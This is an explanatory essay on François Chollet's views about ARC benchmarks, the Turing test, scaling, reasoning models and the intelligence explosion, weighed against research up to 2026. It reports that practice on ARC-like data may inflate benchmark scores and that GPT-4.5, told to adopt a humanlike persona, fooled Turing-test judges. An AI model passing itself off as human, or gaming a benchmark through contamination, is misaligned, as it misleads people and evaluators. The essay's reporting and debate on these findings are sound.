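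In May 2025 o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a result Chollet and colleagues regard as little more than noise. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24%. By the spring of 2026 the foundation was citing the leading companies' progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that their models had become very good at reasoning.

The foundation also believes that practice, deliberate or not, has inflated scores on both tests. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids written as numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which color. The model's reasoning still used ARC's color code, describing 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC material, though it does not show how much that data raised its score. A company can also have a model invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers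 and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. In 2020 Chollet told Fridman that a program able to generate every possible ARC task would completely invalidate the test.

### Do the solvers learn the rule?

A right answer does not prove that a solver found the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examined this by testing three reasoning models on ARC-like tasks sorted by concept. The models sometimes relied on unintended shortcuts, and at other times produced a plausible rule but failed to apply it.

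Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, went further in September 2026. They reasoned that a person who has grasped a rule can do more with it than fill in one grid. For each task, they showed a model the usual demonstrations and asked it to do five other things:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
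- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

On the 400 ARC training tasks, the five tested models gave the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time. They passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks, a drop of 25 to 52 percentage points depending on the model. On 50 new handmade tasks, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time.

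Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues found stronger evidence of inconsistency in cases where a model had written a correct program for a rule but then got another question about the same rule wrong. On the ARC training tasks, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. So the models had mostly contradicted a rule they had stated correctly, rather than misread it.

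The results call for caution, partly because the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort. The team also checked that people could solve the new tasks in the ordinary way, but not how people would do on the five extra tests. A careful person might make mistakes on some of those too.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Chollet told Fridman that Turing meant it as a thought experiment in a philosophical argument. He said it makes a poor goal for AI research because it leaves judges to define and measure intelligence, and they may have no method and may be biased or inconsistent. It also rewards deception. If physicists had to convince a panel that teleportation had occurred, Chollet said, the magician David Copperfield could do it in his Las Vegas show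 without advancing physics.

Fridman hoped that fooling many judges for an hour would prove harder than building real intelligence. Chollet thought people are easy to fool because they see minds everywhere. Even a rock looks happy to them if it has a smiley face painted on it. The contest record at the time favored Fridman. Jones and Bergen (2023) note in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize.

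Chollet also predicted that being indistinguishable from a human would be the very last step in creating machine intelligence, and that the first systems with strong, humanlike powers of generalization would not seem human at all. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (March 2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it, rather than the real person, as the human 73% of the time. Two months later, no system had scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

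Machines could therefore imitate humans in a short chat before they could generalize strongly, at least as Chollet measures it. He could reply that imitating a human for five minutes is far from being indistinguishable from one. The result also supports his objection to the Turing test, since a machine passed it while showing little of the ability he considers most important.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the score Chollet wanted

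Fridman's best argument for the Turing test was that it is interactive. He said a person taking ARC can only observe the test and cannot talk to it or change it. Chollet agreed that interaction is a good way to force a system to adapt. He had originally wanted to score each ARC task by the number of attempts a solver needed, so that solvers could form hypotheses and test them, as scientists do. He thought such a test would be very difficult to make.

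ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, takes up much of this idea. It consists of 135 small games, of which 110 are hidden, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but no instructions, and has to discover by experiment both how the game works and what counts as winning. Where Chollet had imagined counting attempts at an answer, the ARC Prize Foundation counts every action, including exploration:

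score for a level = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the machine needs)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. Extra thinking between moves does not lower the score.

At launch, the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. A system that finished every level but used twice as many actions as the human standard would score 25%.

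That standard is fairly demanding. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game if at least two finished it. It then based the standard for each level on roughly the middle result among those who completed that level. Many ordinary players would therefore score below 100%, and a machine could beat some of them while still scoring below 100% itself.

Software wrapped around a model can raise its score because the software can contain some of its makers' understanding of the games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with software from Duke University, but in another it scored 0% either way. The foundation therefore excludes custom setups from its official ranking, although it expects the most general ideas in them to become part of the models themselves. The foundation will consider the test beaten when a system matches human efficiency, on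 average, across hidden games it has never seen.

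## Doubts about larger language models and an intelligence explosion

Lex Fridman asked whether talking to a GPT model with 100 trillion parameters, closer to the number of connections in a human brain, would be different in nature. Chollet did not think so. He expected bigger models to write ever more plausible text but keep GPT-3's flaws. Some of his reasons have held up better than others.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

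In-context learning means that a language model performs a task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Chollet suspected that GPT-3 was matching the examples to a task from its training data rather than building a model of a new task. He conceded that such a giant associative memory might be a large part of intelligence, but not all of it.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a way to separate the two. They gave GPT-3 and two other families of models classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. In one version they labeled the examples at random. A model cannot learn from such examples which label goes with which text, so if it still does well, it must have recognized the task. In another version they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn from the examples what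 each symbol stood for.

Models did clearly better than chance with random labels, but making them larger or giving them more examples didn't improve that result. Both changes did help with arbitrary symbols. Chollet was therefore right about part of what GPT-3 did, but wrong to expect that scale would add nothing else. The novelty in this experiment is shallow, though, because a model that already distinguishes praise from complaint only has to learn new names for them. Chollet was still unimpressed in August 2024, when he attributed apparent progress in the models' weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

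### Plausible but false

Chollet's second complaint was that plausibility was the only constraint on GPT-3's text. Users could easily make the model state falsehoods or contradict itself, and could get opposite answers by wording the same question differently. He did not think more layers and more data would fix this.

OpenAI soon improved GPT-3's answers by training it on human feedback, without making it larger. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained GPT-3 further toward what people preferred. On tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, the retrained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with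 175 billion. This supports Chollet's diagnosis, since the gain came from adding a constraint. Developers have since expanded this second stage of training, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits with teaching models to be honest as well as to write code and solve science problems.

Language models still make errors. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions. The older model answered nearly all of them and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer one was wrong 26% of the time, mainly because it declined to answer about half the questions, and it gave slightly fewer correct answers. In September 2026, Beger and colleagues found that models still contradicted rules they had correctly written out as programs.

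### Programs unlike those in the training data

Chollet said that GPT-3 could write programs it had seen in training but would not generalize to new problems, because one cannot interpolate between programs. A blend of two working programs usually does not run, whereas a blend of two photographs of a face still looks roughly like a face. Even changing a single character can break a program.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a fairly clean counterexample. Language models propose changes to a program, ordinary software runs and scores each version, and the best versions go back into the prompt for another round. One of its problems was multiplying two four-by-four grids of complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that needs 48 and,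 like Strassen's, can be reused to multiply larger grids. No one had written that procedure down, so the models could not have copied it.

A result from October 2026 extends the point to longer work. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) devised eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research and kept them secret, so that no model could have trained on the solutions. One model designs experiments, and a separate coding agent writes the programs, runs them and reports back. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designing the experiments, the pair matched the best human expert's score using less than half as much computing for experiments. The individual programs may still have consisted of familiar parts. But if Chollet counts new combinations of familiar parts as something a language model can produce, the claim that it cannot handle new problems rules out very little.

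### The supply of data

Chollet was most definite that a lack of training text would hold progress back, since OpenAI had already used a crawl of practically the entire web. Google might find more text, he said, but only incrementally more, and nobody would be able to train on a hundred times as much. He did not think model size or training time would be an obstacle, because larger models and longer training were both becoming cheaper.

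OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, 120 times as many. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish such counts for their latest models, but Alibaba's figure is enough to refute the forecast. Besides collecting text from the web, Alibaba used one model to extract text from scanned and PDF documents and others to write textbooks, exercises and code. Chollet was right that readily available text was running short, but he underestimated how much more developers could produce.

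If data had stopped progress, the models' ability to predict text would have leveled off. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this ability in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as confirmation that the ability has not leveled off. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of text. This is close to the idea that thinking is compression, which Chollet told Fridman he had given up.

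### Explicit reasoning and reasoning models

Chollet's remedy was to have a language model supply knowledge, concepts and common sense, and have people write explicit reasoning programs that used them. In a travel planner, for instance, the model might predict which towns a customer would enjoy, while a program ensured that the trains connected and the total stayed within budget. He thought deep learning was good at perception and intuition but poorly suited to explicit reasoning.

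Program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples, would remove the human programmer from this arrangement. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 possible operations at each step, there are 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow each step to three promising operations, only 59,049 would remain. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in January 2025 to develop this combination of program synthesis and neural networks.

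Meanwhile, OpenAI had taken a different approach with its reasoning models, beginning with o1 in September 2024. It trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its working on problems whose answers software can check, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This can improve a model without improving its predictions of text. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

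In his December 2024 analysis of o3, Chollet presented it as a break with earlier language models. He guessed that it searched through many chains of reasoning, perhaps with a second model evaluating them, much as Go programs search through moves. He regarded each chain as a program written in ordinary language, and o3 as a form of program search guided by deep learning. He saw a weakness in this approach, because a program written in English cannot be run to check whether it works, as code can.

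OpenAI's Nat McAleese gave a simpler account, in which o1 was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning and o3 had more of the same training. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided open evidence for this view in January 2025. It rewarded a language model for correct answers in a required format, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek also tried the kind of guided search that Chollet had imagined and could not get it to work well at scale.

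Reasoning models support Chollet's diagnosis better than his remedy. In a June 2025 talk at the startup investor Y Combinator, he said that a roughly 50,000-fold increase in the scale of pretraining, the initial training on text, had raised scores on the original ARC only from 0% to about 10%. As he had predicted, something else had to change. But the change was mostly more training of the same kind of network, and nobody had to write the reasoning programs. Chollet calls the model's written working a program, but by that definition almost any step-by-step thinking is one.

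### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design an even better one.

Whether improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the speed of research and the first round takes 12 months. If every round requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the rounds take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into four years. If every round requires three times as much work, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. In the first case, a real system would eventually reach some physical limit, but perhaps only after a great many rounds.

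Chollet expects something like the second case. In episode 38 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said his argument was not a mathematical proof. He granted that self-improving systems exist and that exponential growth in one narrow skill is probably possible to some extent.

Chollet starts from the claim that all intelligence is specialized. An octopus is good at solving the problems an octopus faces, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for long. Humans have little working memory and find it hard to imagine their own lives even five or ten years ahead.

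He also argues that intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together, so improving the brain alone need not achieve much. His example is Einstein, a genius who met a great problem at the right time and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, adds that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world, and that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions. Because no single person could build an AI, Chollet concludes that no single AI could build a better one either, and that this is the work of a whole civilization.

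Any improvement runs into a new bottleneck. Chollet asks listeners to imagine a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would keep it from reaching infinite speed, and without air, another limit would, such as the speed of light.

His main evidence is science, which he considers the closest existing thing to a self-improving superhuman AI because it produces computers and instruments that speed up further research. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, but he says progress has been roughly steady. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had experts judge the importance of discoveries from different decades and found no upward trend. Chollet had already made this claim about progress in 2012, in *The Singularity is not coming*. He attributes the lack of acceleration to the growing amount that researchers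 must learn, the effort of coordinating them and the cost of experiments once the easy ones are done.

He also told Fridman that society expects steady progress and adjusts its spending to maintain it. This explanation weakens the argument because, if it is right, the historical record reflects how much people chose to invest and cannot show what would happen if millions of AI researchers suddenly became available.

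A year later, in episode 120, Chollet thought intelligence likely has a hard limit, but one far above the human level. He also said that culture, as "externalized cognition", can grow beyond what any one brain can do. Both remarks leave plenty of room for machines to surpass people, and his doubts about Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, leave more. He argued that a faster connection to the brain would achieve little because the brain itself is slow. He said that a conscious thought can take seconds to form and that people who read faster understand less. In episode 38, however, he had said that the brain is not what holds smart people back. If slow thinking does hold them back, a machine that thinks faster would overcome that limit.

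### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded to Chollet's 2017 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments did not rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

Against the claim about specialization, he compared ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for exactly one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips:

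chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. It does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the coin that suits that rule best, and far better on most others. A person is more general still, and would notice if every head were followed by exactly two tails. In a world with regularities, some predictors can be much more general than others despite the No Free Lunch theorem, and Chollet's 2019 paper largely accepts this.

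Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs experience of its environment, but said this does not mean it needs a lot of experience or a long time to gain it. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go in three days by playing against itself. He thought the example of high-IQ people proved little because all humans have nearly the same brain. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, no human could walk on the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees cannot build rockets.

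He was equally skeptical that it takes a civilization to outdo a civilization. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people coordinating online, which suggests that human brains combine inefficiently. On bottlenecks, he guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, which would still be a great deal. He broadly accepted that recent science had advanced only at a steady pace, which he blamed on human institutions. He also pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages.

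Some of Yudkowsky's examples prove less than he suggests. Go has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of games quickly, whereas research often has to wait for experiments. Chollet had already addressed the Go example in his concession about narrow skills. The world economy is a counterexample to Chollet's claim that no real system grows exponentially, but at 3% a year it takes more than 20 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky's better point is that growth can have a limit without the limit being near. Chollet himself thinks that humans are far below it.

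### AI that does AI research

By the end of 2026, researchers could look at the feedback loop directly. Pachocki's data give the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, a measure of how badly each model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the yearly fall in perplexity itself grew from about 2% to about 14%.

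This is hard to reconcile with steady progress, but it does not show what caused the change. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and much more computing power all at once. If so, the curve shows a company catching up. The data also come from a single company and include less than a year of the faster trend.

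METR had separately assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, used that assessment to examine the loop in stages: better AI provides more research labor, more labor produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He believes research has sped up about twofold without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments. That counts against strong versions of Chollet's bottleneck argument. A shortage could still slow research later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version of the argument, and he regards an explosion as far from inevitable.

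Another skeptic, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a forum thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI labor explains any of Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so both may have benefited from the same new training method at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates a general speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows no speed-up. That measure uses unusual machine learning problems and allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

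TasteVal measures something closer to research ability. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and measured how much computing power a model needed to match the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

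When Jaffe and Sherburn looked at the final scores instead, the acceleration disappeared, and performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both results can be correct, because if extra computing brings ever smaller gains, even a slight improvement in score can have the same effect as doubling the computing. Efficiency gains matter for a feedback loop because they let a fixed supply of chips do more. Judging by the scores, though, the research itself may be improving much more slowly, which fits the diminishing returns that Chollet describes.

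TasteVal also gives the models their problems, though choosing problems is a large part of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests could underrate a model with good but unusual ideas, because disagreeing with human researchers is not always a mistake. Still, they suggest that choosing what to work on is a likely next bottleneck, which more computing power would not obviously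 remove.
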